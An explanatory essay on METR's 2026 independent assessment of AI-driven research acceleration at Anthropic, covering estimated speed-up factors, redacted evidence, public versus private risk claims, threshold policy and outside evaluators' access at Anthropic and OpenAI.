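METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, based on combined benchmark scores, gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2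 times its old pace without AI.

The argument that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate does not work once the data include unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could still make that argument.

The public can't check most of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that important evidence is missing.

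METR also compared Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. An outsider with only the public report could not have known how close the company was to a factor of 2.

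In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, though METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. In both reviews, METR judged whether the company was right separately from whether it had shown that it was right, which a company's own report is unlikely to do.

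The case also shows that thresholds are hard to apply when estimates are uncertain. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can say with confidence whether the factor is above 2. A policy therefore needs to specify what the company will do when the interval includes the threshold. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this, because its threshold for AI-accelerated progress also applies when the company expects to reach it. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

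Anthropic had begun to widen outside access before METR published its assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR's assessment would be hard to repeat, since another team would need Anthropic's permission and the redacted data.

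OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary, so the companies decide how much the evaluators see.

Even complete access to a developer's records wouldn't show what happened to its users afterward. To find out whether people who ask a chatbot about chest pain reach hospital sooner, researchers would have to connect the company's records with the hospital's. With users' consent, an independent body could match the two sets of records and release only totals. Neither the company nor the hospital would see the other's records, and researchers could compare the users with similar patients who hadn't consulted a chatbot.
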